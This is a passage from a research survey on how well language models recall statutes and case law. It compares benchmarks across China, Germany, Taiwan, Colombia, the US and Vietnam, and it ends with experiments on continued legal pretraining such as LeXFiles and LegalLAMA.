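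GPT-3 did far worse at recalling a section's text from its citation. Given a prompt of the form "The text of __ U.S. Code section __ is:", it never recited a section exactly. It always wrote in Congress's dry, numbered style, sometimes giving the gist of the right section and often the gist of a different one. Its average BLEU score was only 7.11 out of 100, even though the researchers removed the brevity penalty because GPT-3 tended to give only the key part of a section.

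They then checked whether the section number influenced what GPT-3 wrote. They compared each recitation with every section in the same title and ranked the sections by similarity. The requested section came first for 8 of the 530 recitations. The average was 0.48 on a scale where 0 means that the requested section was always the best match and 0.5 means that the number made no difference. GPT-3 had learned the style of American statutes and a fair amount about what they cover, but almost nothing about which section number goes with which text.

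### CLaw and the statutes of China

*CLaw* is the most detailed of these tests. Xu and colleagues collected all 306 of China's national statutes, with every historical version they could find, and split them into 64,849 entries, down to the subparagraph. Each question gives the date of the version it asks about, so a model that recites a repealed text gets the question wrong. Older Chinese tests could not ensure this because their questions were undated. The researchers gave both tasks to ten general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025.

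Even at the article level, models often failed to give the correct citation for a given text. Among the Chinese models, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro got 58.8% right, DeepSeek-V3 56.1%, DeepSeek-R1 55.8% and Qwen2.5-Max 24.1%. All six non-Chinese models, including GPT-4.1, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 24.1%.

At paragraph level, the models' average accuracy fell to about a third of its article-level figure. Part of the reason may be that Chinese statutes number their articles but not the paragraphs inside them, so a model that has memorised an article word for word still has to recall where the paragraphs break and count them. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, overtook Doubao at this level, scoring almost five points higher.

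Doubao was the best at reciting text from a citation, with a BLEU score of 0.451, against 0.253 for DeepSeek-V3 in second place and 0.018 for GPT-4o. The gap between Doubao and GPT-4o was much smaller in BERTScore, at 0.808 to 0.592. Xu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o can often paraphrase the gist of a provision that it can't quote. They may be right, but a fluent answer about the wrong provision could also get a middling BERTScore, as GPT-3's recitations suggest.

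The errors of DeepSeek-R1 show how much can go wrong between knowing a law and reciting the right piece of it.

- Asked for Article 63 of the Road Traffic Safety Law, it recited the whole of Article 62 and then Article 63, both correctly. ROUGE-L, counted by character, would give this answer less than 0.5.
- In a provision of the Patent Law on secrecy reviews, it replaced "procedures, time limits" with "specific measures".
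- Asked for a paragraph of the 2017 Civil Procedure Law, it gave the text of a much older version.
- For an article on foreigners with permanent residence, it invented a rule about travellers stranded by natural disasters and equipment failure.

The model sometimes refused to answer. It would not recite a customs law from April 2024, saying that its knowledge ended in July 2024, even though the law predates that cutoff. In another case it cited unspecified "relevant regulations".

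Refusals matter most for o1, which had the worst results on the citation task and often replied that it could not give the answer. Xu and colleagues did not calculate an abstention rate, though they plan to, so o1's score combines gaps in its knowledge with refusals to answer. OpenAI's models may know somewhat more Chinese law than the ranking suggests, but probably not enough to close the gap, since GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also trailed far behind.

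### Does repetition matter more than size?

Xu and colleagues take this ranking to suggest that size alone is not enough for a model to memorise statutes, and that more intensive repetition of the text during training may play a crucial role. *CLaw* can't confirm this, because the companies behind the non-Chinese models do not publish the models' sizes, and no outsider knows how often a given statute appeared in any model's training data.

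A newer German test, *GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), provides a better check. One of its two tasks gave 32 models the citations of 200 German provisions and asked for the exact wording, without search. Half were the provisions that appear most often in the solutions to a set of public law exam cases, and half were those German courts cite most. The score is ROUGE-L out of 100. Of the 32 models, 25 have published parameter counts, from 3 billion to 685 billion. The table also gives each model's score on Artificial Analysis's general index.

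| Model | Parameters | General index | Exam provisions | Court provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | undisclosed | 63 | 74.5 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | undisclosed | 56 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 16 | 56.5 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 52 | 50.8 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 685 billion | 33 | 33.8 | 27.3 |
| Soofi-S-Isar | 32 billion | – | 26.2 | 24.9 |
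| Qwen3.6-35B | 35 billion | 32 | 23.6 | 20.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 14 | 23.1 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 11 | 10.3 | 10.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 6 | 7.7 | 8.5 |

Larger models generally scored higher on the exam provisions. Across the 25 models, the rank correlation between total parameters and score was about 0.85, where 1 would mean identical rankings. No model with fewer than 20 billion parameters reached 10 on those provisions, and a model could probably score that low by writing German that merely sounds like a statute.

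But models of the same size can score very differently. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 differ in size by less than 2%, yet Mistral's model scored 23 points higher on both sets of provisions. Its general index is much lower, so general ability can't explain the gap. The DeepSeek family was near the top on Chinese statutes, while the best open-weight model on German statutes came from Mistral, a French company. The most likely explanation is that each company's training text contained more of some countries' law than others'.

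Even this does not show that repetition of *legal* text is the cause. A model trained on more German in general might recite any German text better, and a test on well-known non-legal German texts would help to separate the two explanations. The results for models trained with an emphasis on German are also mixed. Soofi-S-Isar, whose developers gave German more weight in pretraining, scored two and a half times as high as Qwen3-32B, which has the same number of parameters. But Qwen3.6-35B nearly matched it with no reported emphasis on German, and EuroLLM-22B, built for the official languages of the European Union, scored only 9.9. Xu and colleagues are right that size is not enough, but size has a stronger influence than their ranking suggests, and repetition of legal text remains a plausible guess.

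In the German test, Claude Opus 5 also came close to reciting the provisions that courts cite most. It ran inside an agent program while the other models answered directly, but the transcripts show that it opened nothing except the file with the prompt. The best ROUGE-L score in *CLaw* was 0.555, but the comparison is loose because *CLaw* covers every national statute, including obscure ones, while the German test covers 200 provisions that lawyers use often.

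### Passing the exam without the citations

Models that are better at verbatim recall also tend to show more legal skill. Zubaer and colleagues had the 32 models write full legal opinions on 81 exam-style cases without search, and three of the models then marked all the opinions against a reference solution. Correcting for the markers' leniency towards their own work lowered their scores by less than 3 points and did not change the ranking. Recitation of the exam provisions had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the quality of the opinions, and 0.75 after controlling for the general index. In *CLaw*, too, models that located statutes more accurately wrote better analyses of court cases.

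Yet when Zubaer and colleagues gave seven of the models the provisions that the reference solutions cite, the opinions improved by only 2 to 6 points out of 100. The gain should have been much larger if not knowing the wording were the main obstacle. A model that can recite a provision has probably also read a lot of commentary and case law about it, and that wider knowledge may explain its better opinions.

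*TW-LegalBench* shows that models' recall of the law does not always match their exam skill. It tested 13 models on the essay questions from Taiwan's examinations for lawyers and for judges and prosecutors. Five models scored above the threshold for lawyers, which about 11% of candidates reach. None reached the threshold for judges and prosecutors, and the best human candidates scored more than 100 points above the best model. The comparison with people is rough because two of the tested models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, marked the models' answers, while human examiners marked the human candidates' answers.

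In a separate task, the models read the facts of 535 criminal cases and had to name the provisions that the court applied. Every model got fewer than 10% of its citations right.

| Model | Correct | Statute does not exist | Real statute, wrong for the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Taiwan-8B | 9.9% | 15.1% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7% | 24.1% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 15.5% | 81.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.3% | 9.9% | 89.8% |

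This test is harder than a recall test because the model has to work out which law applies before citing it, so some of the mistakes are surely failures of analysis. The invented statutes are clearer evidence of poor recall. A small model with 8 billion parameters, trained on Taiwanese text, scored highest, and the researchers attribute its lead to memorisation. On the essays, the same model was the weakest of the 13 and left out most of the points that examiners look for. The researchers warn that a model may have read the cases in the test, since Taiwanese court judgments have long been public, so they advise against testing memorisation in this way.

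Newer models cite more accurately, though unevenly. Manrique and colleagues checked 5,140 citations in free-text answers on Colombian law, which 15 models wrote without internet access. They found that 53.2% were correct, 45.2% named a real provision that did not support the point, and 1.6% named one that doesn't exist. GPT-5.4 got 90.3% right and Nvidia's Nemotron 49B only 23.1%. GPT-5.4 also judged the citations, but a legal team that checked a sample by hand agreed with 91% of its verdicts on them.

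The Colombian models did worst on questions that asked for a single exact fact. Seven of the ten hardest free-text questions asked for either the name of the judge behind a ruling or the article of a recent statute, and four of those seven concerned the same 2022 law on conciliation. Models that did well on multiple choice also did well on free text, with a rank correlation of 0.94, so the multiple-choice score is a decent guide to which model is better, though a poor guide to whether a lawyer could rely on a citation that the model produces from memory.

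### Where the recall comes from

All of these tests used finished models, so some of the recall may come from post-training. In the memorisation stage of *LegalOne*, for example, the developers gave their model the name of a statute or the number of an article, had it complete the text, and used the ROUGE score as the reward. The questions in some tests also resemble training material. *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026) has a recitation task on 3,165 provisions and writes each question in the standard format for fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers.

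Fine-tuning can also teach a model to cite without teaching it the law. *GRACE* (2026) describes CLeAR-4B, a small model fine-tuned on Canadian legal questions with the relevant act always in the prompt. With the act supplied, 19.5% of its citations had no support in the source text. Without the act, 83.2% had no support, but the model still wrote fluent legal prose, with more quotations per answer than before fine-tuning.

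Results from one pair of models do suggest that statute recall comes from pretraining. DeepSeek made R1 by further training the base model behind DeepSeek-V3, so the two share their pretraining but had different post-training. Their article accuracy in *CLaw* was almost the same, at 55.8% and 56.1%. In the German test, R1 scored 27.3 on the exam provisions and a later version of V3 scored 25.0, while the gap in their legal opinions was larger, with R1 almost seven points ahead. Post-training seems to have improved how R1 uses the law without much changing its recall of statutes, though this is only one pair, and V3 recited Chinese statutes somewhat better than R1 did.

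A cleaner test would be to ask base models and their finished versions the same questions. The prompt that Blair-Stanek and colleagues used for GPT-3 would work unchanged, because a base model only has to continue the sentence.

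## Whether models know the most-discussed law better

If models learn law in pretraining, they should know a law better the more often it appears in their training text. GPT-3 recalled a few much-discussed tax provisions unusually well, which hinted at this, but a proper test requires counting how often each law or case appears in the training text. The companies behind the strongest models don't publish that text, so researchers have turned to open corpora and to stand-ins for frequency, such as how often courts cite a case.

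### How much law the open corpora contain

*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes an 825-gibibyte English corpus later used to train several open models. One of its 22 sources, FreeLaw, consists of 51 gibibytes of opinions from American federal and state courts, or about 3.6 million documents according to *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022). The developers left out separate records on judges, dockets and citations. Each pass through the Pile covers FreeLaw one and a half times, which brings its share of the training mix to 6.1%, four times that of English Wikipedia.

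*Pile of Law* (2022) describes a 256-gigabyte collection of legal text that is also mostly American. Its training portion includes 42 gigabytes of contracts and 6 gigabytes of hearings in the US Congress, but only 1.3 gigabytes from EUR-Lex, the European Union's database of its own law. It has very little text that explains the law to students, with 87 megabytes of casebooks and about one megabyte of bar exam outlines.

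*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer corpus, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, that also tilts towards America. The corpus contains 40 million pages of American court decisions from the Caselaw Access Project, another 900,000 cases from 479 courts, and documents from US federal agencies. Its only foreign government or legal source is Hansard, the record of UK parliamentary debates. Copyright partly explains this, because anything that US federal employees write for the government is in the public domain. Commercial developers also train on crawled web pages, which probably include more foreign law, but outsiders don't know the proportions.

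A collection of court opinions contains most opinions about once, whether they are landmarks or obscure. But other texts also repeat what the landmarks say. Later opinions on diversity jurisdiction restate the rule in *Hertz*, as do textbooks and law firms' websites. A model trained on FreeLaw has therefore probably seen the opinion in an obscure case, but it has seen discussions of *Hertz* many times.

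### What the models of 2023 knew about American cases

Dahl and colleagues tested whether models know prominent cases better. They sampled 5,000 cases from each level of the federal courts (the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts), spread across years and regions. They then asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 their fourteen kinds of question, with more than 200,000 queries per model.

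For nine kinds of question, such as who wrote the majority opinion, legal databases supplied the right answers. The other five, including a case's facts and its central holding, have no recorded answer. For these, Dahl and colleagues asked each model the same question twice, with some randomness in its output, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. Contradictory answers can't both be right, but a model can repeat a mistake, so this method finds only a minimum rate of false answers. They applied it to just 100 cases per court level. The true rate was probably high, since Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, checked 300 of the models' statements of holdings by hand and confirmed only 42.

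On questions with recorded answers, the share of false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Every model did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on district court cases. Dahl and colleagues counted declined answers as not false, so a lower pooled rate does not necessarily mean more correct answers. The table separates GPT-4's answers to two of the questions into false, declined and correct, with the correct share calculated by subtraction.

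| GPT-4's answers | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation: false | 68.9% | 46.8% | 27.0% |
| Citation: declined | 17.5% | 52.7% | 72.9% |
| Citation: correct | 13.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Author: false | 79.9% | 96.2% | 92.1% |
| Author: declined | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Author: correct | 19.8% | 3.7% | 7.8% |

GPT-4 knew almost none of the citations of district court cases, but it gave false citations least often for these cases because it usually declined to answer. The shares of correct answers fit the idea that models know the most-discussed cases best, although GPT-4 correctly named the author of district court opinions more often than the author of appeals opinions.

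Some questions are also harder for lower-court cases for reasons unrelated to training text. When Dahl and colleagues asked models which court had decided a case, they included its citation in the prompt. Only Supreme Court decisions appear in *U.S. Reports*, so a citation to that series identified the court, and the models almost never got those cases wrong. An appeals court citation leaves 13 possible courts, and a district court citation leaves 94.

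Dahl and colleagues measured the prominence of Supreme Court cases by PageRank, which gives a case a high score when many other cases cite it, especially cases that are themselves much cited. Models gave fewer false answers about more prominent cases. For GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, the rate of false answers fell sharply above about the 90th percentile of prominence, so most of the improvement was in the top tenth of cases. Llama 2 showed no such sharp drop. An average over all cases would hide where the improvement occurs, and Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, make the same criticism of common tests of rare knowledge.

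Performance also varied by date, with models doing best on decisions from the decades after the Second World War, particularly those of the Warren Court (1953–1969), and worst on the oldest and newest. The training cutoff can't explain the poor results on the newest cases, because the sample of Supreme Court cases ended in 2015, well before the models' training text did. More likely, later courts and commentators had had less time to write about them.

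Geographic differences fit this pattern less well. Among the federal courts of appeals, models did best on the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, and on the Second, Third and First. They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers often regard as the most influential. A court's prestige may be a poor guide to how much text discusses its decisions. Among the district courts, models did well on New York, as its prominence would predict, but also on Hawaii and Idaho.

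Given two Supreme Court cases, one of which cited the other, models were wrong 45–50% of the time about whether the cases agreed, which is little better than chance. They could sometimes match a case to a name or number without being able to identify how it related to the surrounding law.

### What newer models do

All four models are several generations old. Liu and colleagues ran a different test on eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, which came out in late 2025. They asked each model to write the same 92 legal documents, such as the kinds of motions that had got filers into trouble, and checked more than 8,000 case citations. A citation counted as false if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match the reference.

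About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were false, compared with 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. GPT-3.5 also mostly cited landmark cases, and the median case it cited had been cited more than 500 times. For GPT-4o, that median was as low as 105. GPT-4o therefore cited less famous cases than GPT-3.5 with a much lower error rate, which suggests that it knew such cases better.

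These rates aren't comparable with the 58% for GPT-4, because a model drafting a motion picks the cases it cites, while Dahl and colleagues picked cases at random. GPT-5.1's higher rate also doesn't show that it knows less law than GPT-4o, because newer models cite more cases per document, and a model can avoid errors by citing only what it is sure of. The number of court matters involving false AI output is an even weaker guide to what models know. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a tracker of 2,203 such matters, 1,264 of them from 2026, but that total also depends on how many people now use these tools and how many check the results.

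If repetition drives recall, models should also know statutes better than individual court decisions, since one article of a code appears in many judgments. Models' answers to the Japanese bar exam show this gap. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate found that 66.9% of the models' mentions of precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of their mentions of statutes. However, some prompts supplied law, and the models made fewer false mentions in response to those prompts, so the gap may partly reflect what the models could read in the prompt.

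### Fame is only a stand-in for frequency

Besides repetition in pretraining, one explanation for the pattern in the American cases is the models' guessing habits. When asked who wrote an opinion, Llama 2 named Justice Story far too often, and PaLM 2 favoured Justice McLean. Suppose a model names the Ninth Circuit in 30% of its answers, whatever the case. It will get about 30% of Ninth Circuit cases right without knowing any of them, and it will seem to know California's federal law better than Kansas's. To remove this effect, a researcher would compare accuracy on each court's cases with how often the model names that court when it is wrong.

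Asking models whether a case exists has the same problem. GPT-3.5 correctly answered yes for nearly all the real cases, but it also answered yes for 66% of invented Supreme Court cases and 97% of invented district court cases. Llama 2, when given examples in the prompt, answered no for every real case.

Post-training could also favour famous cases, because people who write example dialogues about law are more likely to choose *Brown v. Board of Education* than an unremarkable contract dispute. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open problem how to tell whether a model memorised a text in pretraining or in later training. Famous cases may also be easier to describe, since later writers have summarised them in a single sentence.

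Outside law, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) tested open models with public training text on trivia questions. For a question such as where the poet Dante was born, the researchers counted the pretraining documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when roughly ten documents mentioned both terms, and more than 55% when roughly 10,000 did. The count is crude because a document can mention both terms without answering the question. When the researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, 33% answered the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

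Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, and found that people who had the background text in front of them did best on those questions. They also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus, then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that many documents had covered, and both did badly on questions that few had covered. The second model had trained for fewer steps, which made it slightly weaker overall, but the results are still strong evidence that repetition causes recall.

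A further result suggests that a case's citation count predicts accuracy only roughly. When fewer than five documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, the number of documents that mentioned the subject alone no longer predicted accuracy. PageRank resembles that count of documents mentioning the subject alone. Later opinions that cite *Hertz* often restate its rule, but few mention that Justice Breyer wrote the opinion. A case's fame should therefore help a model more with the holding than with the author, but Dahl and colleagues pooled the different questions when they plotted prominence.

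A direct count is possible in law because Kandpal and colleagues included the GPT-Neo models, which were trained on the Pile, a dataset that contains FreeLaw's court opinions. A researcher could count the opinions that contain both a case's name and the key words of its holding, and see whether that count predicts recall better than PageRank does. The GPT-Neo models have at most 20 billion parameters, so they may know too little law for the result to be clear.

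Besides frequency, deduplication and the order of training also affect how much text a model memorises. The research that Xiong and colleagues review finds that models seldom memorise passages with few copies in the training text, and that removing duplicates cuts verbatim recall about tenfold. Models also tend to forget text from early in training unless they see it again. Two developers could therefore train on the same legal text and get models that recite different amounts of it, because one removed more duplicates or placed the law later in training.

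Pretraining corpora may be similar in which facts they cover most. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora collected by different teams and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 in how many documents covered each trivia fact. If the same is true of legal text, the same laws will be easy or hard for most model families. For instance, they will all tend to state the rule that most American states follow when asked about a state that doesn't follow it. That would fit the Colombian results, where models from different companies ranked the same way in every area of law and gave the same wrong answers.

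### Law that changed after the training text ended

Pretraining can't teach a model a law made after its training text ended, so researchers can use questions about such laws as a baseline. If a model correctly answers 70% of questions on amendments made before its cutoff and 30% of equally hard questions on later amendments, the 30% must come from guessing, general ability or clues in the questions. The 40-point gap is a rough measure of what the model learned. If the two scores are equal, the test isn't measuring stored law.

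The baseline is imperfect, partly because newspapers and law firms discuss bills before they pass and post-training may use newer text than pretraining. A capable model can also extrapolate. For example, it might correctly guess from past increases that the diversity threshold will next rise to $100,000. Models probably also recall less about laws passed shortly before the cutoff, as the poor results on recent Supreme Court cases suggest, so a comparison should leave out laws from the last year or two before it.

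A model that gives the repealed $50,000 threshold as current has almost certainly learned the earlier rule. Scoring that answer as if the model had learned nothing would understate what it learned.

A larger difficulty is that models may know little about legal change even when their training text covers it. Dahl and colleagues asked models for the year in which the Supreme Court overruled each of 279 cases, and GPT-4 got about 19% right. They also asked when the Court had overruled cases that it never overruled. GPT-4 accepted the false premise 53% of the time, and PaLM 2 accepted it every time. With scores this low on changes before the training cutoff, a drop after it would be hard to detect.

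### The evidence from Vietnam

Vietnam's legislature amends its statutes often, and its law is very different from the American material that dominates open corpora. For *VLegal-Bench*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had lawyers write 10,450 questions based on 55,000 legal documents in force. *Benchmarking Vietnamese Legal Knowledge of Large Language Models*, the 2026 conference version, calls the test VietLegal. In one of its 22 tasks, models identify which article of a law matches a term, concept or question. In another, they identify how legal documents relate to one another, including which ones amend, replace or repeal others. The table gives closed-book accuracy in percent for seven of the models.

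| Model | Finding the article | Tracking changes |
|---|---|---|
| CMC-AI-Legal-32B | 87.9 | 24.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.1 | 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.0 | 25.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 19.2 | 25.5 |

Larger and newer models do better at finding the article, as they should on a test of knowledge, but not at tracking changes. On that task, every model that Nguyen and colleagues list scored between 18% and 28%, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, from 2023, scored highest. If the questions have four options, guessing would produce about the same scores.

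Nguyen and colleagues take the result as a sign that models are fundamentally weak at understanding how Vietnamese legal documents relate. Another possible explanation is that models see these relationships less often in pretraining, since thousands of pages may describe what a land law requires while few mention which decree replaced which. The questions may also be flawed, or the models may misread them, because a test on which a strong model can't beat a very weak one gives no information about either. A useful check would be to supply the documents and see whether the stronger models then do better.

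A model can score well at finding the article without knowing when it applies. No model reached 44% on a related task that required predicting which article or clause applied to a short query.

Nobody has matched the Vietnamese and American questions for difficulty, so the results don't show that models know Vietnamese law worse than American law. They suggest that more Vietnamese training text does not necessarily include more Vietnamese law. SeaLLMs-v3-7B, built for Southeast Asian languages, scored 58.9% on finding the article, and BloomVN-8B, built for Vietnamese, scored 65.3%. The general models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both scored 62.4%. If the lead of some Chinese models on Chinese statutes comes from their training text, the amount of Chinese law in that text may matter more than the total amount of Chinese.

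Nguyen and colleagues also looked for contamination by searching the web for 13-word phrases from 100 of the questions. They found possible overlap in two, both involving the wording of statutes. This makes it less likely that the models had seen the questions, although a web search can't find paraphrases or pages that have since gone offline.

Legal training made a clearer difference than training on Vietnamese text in general. CMC-AI-Legal-32B, which its developers trained further on Vietnamese law, beat the general Qwen2.5-32B by eight points on finding the article and by ten on recalling the meaning of legal terms. It scored slightly lower on sorting questions by topic and almost six points lower on picking out the parts of a provision. Its advantage therefore seems to come from its legal training rather than from being a better model overall, but the two models may differ in other ways,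 and the legal training came after general pretraining.

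## Experiments that change the legal text a model is trained on

An experiment can show whether an advantage like that of CMC-AI-Legal-32B, the Vietnamese legal model, comes from legal training. Researchers train a copy of a model on additional legal text and give the original and the copy the same test. The two have the same size, design and earlier training, so differences between developers can't explain a gap in their scores. Such a gap is stronger evidence of cause than any ranking of finished models, although the added training can raise a score for reasons other than its legal content.

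Researchers call the added training continued pretraining because it uses the same method as pretraining, on a narrower range of text. They can also remove a subject from the training text, as Kandpal and colleagues did with trivia.

### LeXFiles and LegalLAMA

In the fullest experiment of this kind in law, researchers in 2023 assembled LeXFiles, a corpus of about 19 billion tokens of English legal text. It covers the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, India, the European Union and the Council of Europe, whose court applies the European Convention on Human Rights. American documents supplied 94% of the tokens, so the researchers sampled the smaller collections more often during training. This cut the American share to about 71% and raised the Canadian share from 0.4% to 3.7%.

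Both sizes of LexLM started as already trained copies of RoBERTa, a general model from 2019, and were trained for a million more steps on legal text from LeXFiles. RoBERTa and LexLM are much smaller than today's chatbots and learn differently, by filling in hidden words within a passage.

Filling in words is also how the researchers tested them. LegalLAMA, their test of stored legal knowledge, consists of eight cloze tests:

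- the article number in Strasbourg judgments that cite the Convention
- the section number in Canadian judgments that cite the Criminal Code
- the criminal charge in American court opinions
- legal terms in American opinions
- legal terms in judgments of the EU's court
- legal terms in Strasbourg judgments
- the titles of sections in American contracts
- the type of an American contract, from its opening paragraph

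In one passage, an applicant complains under "Article [blank] of the Convention" that prison authorities failed to protect her son's right to life, and the missing number is 2.

The researchers scored the answers by mean reciprocal rank. The model ranks all the possible answers to a test, and a passage scores 1/r if the right answer is in position r. If the right article comes first for one passage, second for another and fifth for a third, the passages score 1, 0.5 and 0.2. Their mean is 0.57, or 57 on a scale of 100. A right answer below first place still gets some credit, so ranking the 13 Convention articles at random would score about 24.

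The researchers tested seven models. They also fine-tuned each one briefly on six legal classification tasks, such as sorting US Supreme Court opinions by area of law. The last column gives the average score on those tasks.

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining text | LegalLAMA average | Canadian code sections | Classification tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 124 million | General | 33.1 | 15.8 | 58.4 |
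| CaseLawBERT | 110 million | US court opinions | 38.0 | 18.4 | 53.9 |
| LegalBERT | 110 million | EU, UK, US and Council of Europe law | 54.8 | 21.9 | 55.0 |
| LexLM-base | 124 million | General, then LeXFiles | 70.8 | 50.6 | 59.0 |
| PoL-BERT | 340 million | Pile of Law, mostly American | 36.8 | 19.9 | 69.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | General | 41.3 | 19.7 | 71.5 |
| LexLM-large | 355 million | General, then LeXFiles | 77.4 | 68.8 | 73.3 |

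LexLM-large's average score was 36 points higher than that of RoBERTa-large, the model it started from. These averages are harmonic means, which a single bad score pulls down sharply. Arithmetic means would be 46.0 for RoBERTa-large, 66.0 for LegalBERT and 78.7 for LexLM-large, so the order is the same but LegalBERT looks considerably better.

The Canadian test is the best evidence that models learned particular laws as well as a legal style. LegalBERT's training data covered the law of several jurisdictions but not Canada's. It scored 91.1 on Convention articles, compared with 41.3 for RoBERTa-large, but beat RoBERTa-large by only two points on the Canadian Criminal Code. LexLM-large, whose training data included Canadian law, beat RoBERTa-large by 49 points on the Code. The test has only 321 passages, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap that wide.

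CaseLawBERT and PoL-BERT, trained almost entirely on American legal text, averaged lower scores across the eight tests than RoBERTa-large, which had no special legal training. The researchers did not expect this and suggest that the two training corpora lacked diversity. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that four of the eight tests concern law outside the United States. On American legal terms, CaseLawBERT scored 66.7, almost the same as LexLM-large and 12 points more than RoBERTa-large.

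PoL-BERT's result is harder to explain, because it scored ten points lower than RoBERTa-large even on American legal terms. It trained from scratch on 130 billion tokens, counting repeats, while RoBERTa trained on about 2 trillion, so it may be worse at using the context around a missing word. But LegalBERT trained from scratch on only 43 billion tokens and did much better, so the amount of training can't be the whole explanation.

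Among the smaller models, LegalLAMA scores did not predict success on the classification tasks. LexLM-base scored more than twice as high as RoBERTa-base on LegalLAMA but led it by less than a point on the tasks, where LegalBERT trailed RoBERTa-base. The three large models ranked in the same order on LegalLAMA and on the tasks. The tasks supply the text to classify, so a model can do well on them with little stored knowledge of the law. Model size mattered much more for the tasks than legal training did.

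The experiment does not rule out three other explanations for LexLM's gains. First, LexLM trained on another 256 billion tokens, and RoBERTa got no matching extra training on general text. Second, LexLM had a new tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. If it splits legal terms into fewer tokens, they become easier to fill in, and the researchers found that answers of more than three tokens were much harder. Third, the test passages were not in LexLM's training text, but they came from the same courts and databases. Courts reuse standard sentences, so LexLM may have completed some passages from familiar wording.

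### More training or more law?

Zheng, Guha and colleagues had already controlled for extra training in *When Does Pretraining Help?* (2021). They started from BERT, the general model on which RoBERTa builds, and trained one copy for a million extra steps on Wikipedia and another for a million extra steps on American court opinions. If the second copy does better, longer training can't be the reason. They also trained a model from scratch on the opinions, with a vocabulary drawn from legal text. The LeXFiles researchers call this model CaseLawBERT.

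After fine-tuning, the models had to spot sentences that overrule an earlier case, spot unfair terms in consumer contracts, and choose the holding of a cited case from five options. Later researchers have also tested modern models on the last task, CaseHOLD. Scores are out of 100.

| Pretraining | Overruling | Contract terms | CaseHOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text, 1 million steps | 95.8 | 72.2 | 61.3 |
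| General text, 2 million steps | 95.8 | 77.3 | 62.3 |
| General text, then court opinions, 1 million steps each | 96.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Court opinions only, 2 million steps, legal vocabulary | 97.4 | 78.7 | 69.5 |

On contract terms, the copy given extra general training gained 5 points, and the copy trained on court opinions gained 2.8. Without the general-training control, the 2.8-point gain would have looked like a benefit of legal text. On CaseHOLD, the extra general steps added 1 point and the same number of legal steps added 6.7, so the content of the text did matter for that task. Zheng and colleagues explain the difference by how closely each task resembles the training text, since court opinions contain many holdings and few consumer contracts.

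A model may pick the right holding in CaseHOLD without recalling the case, though. Each question includes the passage that cites the case, and the model may have learned how judges phrase such citations. The gain from legal pretraining was largest, at 17.6 points, when the models had one example to learn the task from, and it shrank as they were given more. Long post-training on a legal task may therefore hide much of what a model did or did not learn in pretraining.

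In *LexSumm and LexT5*, Santosh, Weiss and Grabmair (2024) repeated the LeXFiles experiment with T5, a general model of a different design. After continued pretraining, its mean reciprocal rank rose on all eight LegalLAMA tests, for example from 0.33 to 0.70 on the Canadian code and from 0.45 to 0.93 on Convention articles. The smallest gains, of 0.07, were on American contract titles and criminal charges, although most of the training text was American. American criminal law may be harder to learn from a corpus of this size because every state has its own code. In a New York example from the LeXFiles paper, the best clue to the missing words "computer crime" is the statute number, article 156 of the state's Penal Law, but the researchers' best model answered "sexual abuse".

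Adding legal text has also helped newer models of this kind. *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models* (2026) reports gains on tasks involving American court opinions after adding 13 billion tokens of opinions to 2 trillion tokens of general training. In *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026), a T5 model trained on 27,000 Indian legal documents summarised Indian judgments better than a copy that received the same fine-tuning without that training. The model is given the judgment it summarises, however, so the gain may come from familiarity with legal writing rather than knowledge of the law.

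### SaulLM and the value of "I don't know"

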